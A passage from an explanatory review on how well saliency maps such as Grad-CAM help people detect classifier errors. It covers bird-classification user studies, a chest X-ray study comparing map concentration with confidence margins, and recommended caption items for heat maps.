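| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Found the true class among four when the model was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Found the true class among four when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Found the predicted class among four when the model was wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

When the model misclassified a bird, participants found the true class barely more often than the 25% expected from guessing. They found the predicted class twice as often. The map for the predicted label apparently stood out whether or not the prediction was right. Someone who sees only that map has little chance of spotting the mistake, and adding the true label's map without naming the label doesn't help much.

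Kim and colleagues describe the high rate of belief in wrong predictions as confirmation bias. The study only partly supports this, because participants may tend to answer "correct" whatever they see, and the researchers had no control group with random or missing maps to measure this tendency. The task of choosing among four classes avoids this problem, so its result is stronger. The participants were also not bird experts, and an ornithologist might recognise that a map marks the wrong part of a wing.

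Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well its map located the object, as measured by the pointing game and other tests. A method that scores higher on localisation tests may therefore be no better at helping people judge predictions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, but that criticism is about explanations that compare image patches with examples and doesn't affect the choice among Grad-CAM maps.

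Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result. They showed 54 online workers maps from two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, for images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, workers rated VGG-16 as more reliable by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM, but also by 1.00 with guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the class. Much of their judgement must therefore have rested on something other than the evidence for the predicted label, perhaps how sharp or tidy the maps looked. The study excluded misclassified images, so it can't show that people would detect an error.

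In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants judged maps of pictures with at least two objects, without knowing which was the target. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants tried to name an object from a heat map and a partly hidden image. Both designs keep the label from giving away the answer, but they test whether a map identifies its target, not whether the prediction is right. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students how much each map made them trust the classification. A rise in trust is an improvement only if it is larger for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

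### Maps compared with confidence

Chapagai and colleagues tested error detection without human readers. They had two networks look for 12 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, two hospitals in Hanoi and the American hospital that supplied the training images. For each reported abnormality, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image. They then checked whether this concentration was higher for correct reports than for false alarms.

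The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct report ranks above a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The alternative was the network's margin, which is the distance between its output and the threshold for reporting an abnormality.

| Hospital and network | Map concentration | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, convolutional network | 0.484 | 0.646 |
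| Training hospital, vision transformer | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Hanoi, convolutional network | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps were of little use at the training hospital. They were more informative in Hanoi for the convolutional network, but still less informative than the margin. Combining the maps with confidence measures, using weights fitted at the training hospital, never raised the score by more than about 0.01. In Hanoi, the combination lowered the convolutional network's score by 0.023, because concentrated maps were slightly more common among errors at the training hospital but less common among errors in Hanoi.

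The measure is crude, since a map can lie entirely within the chest and still mark the wrong spot. A radiologist looking for a particular lesion could judge the map better. But Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which explanations didn't protect clinicians from the harm done by a systematically biased model.

The maps were more informative about abnormalities that the network had missed. With the convolutional network, maps for missed abnormalities were more concentrated than maps for abnormalities that were truly absent, probably because the network had found some evidence but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin already captures most of this information. Adding map concentration improved the detection of missed abnormalities at Stanford by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two networks, but only after the researchers refitted the weights with labels from that hospital.

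### What to report beside a map

A heat map needs a caption that states what the map explains and how confident the model was. In their checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report the exact output and whether they took absolute values or normalised, clipped, smoothed or thresholded the values before display. They offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Its ten items don't include the true and predicted labels or their probabilities, which a reader needs to interpret a mistake. For the husky in the snow, a full caption would contain the following.

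| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Wolf logit minus husky logit |
| Predicted label | Wolf, probability 0.766 |
| True label | Husky, probability 0.171, ranked second of three |
| Method and reference | Gradient times input, with a baseline of zero |
| Scaling | Signed values divided by 2.5, with no values removed |

Showing the probabilities is the easiest way to protect readers from an explanation that overstates the predicted label. In the coin example, printing "0.5" beside the single displayed signal would correct the impression that the probability is 0.8. Jethani and colleagues point out that without the probabilities, a reader would also have to look at the explanations for all the other classes, which is impractical with a thousand classes.

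The scaling entry should give the number the software divided the values by. If the display shows only the highest values, the entry should also state the cut-off and whether negative values were left out.

The caption should include the true label when the reader is analysing a known error. When the reader has to decide whether the prediction is right, the true label and any map made with it should stay hidden until after the decision. Maps for the model's two or three most probable classes are safe to show before the decision, because selecting those classes doesn't require the true label.
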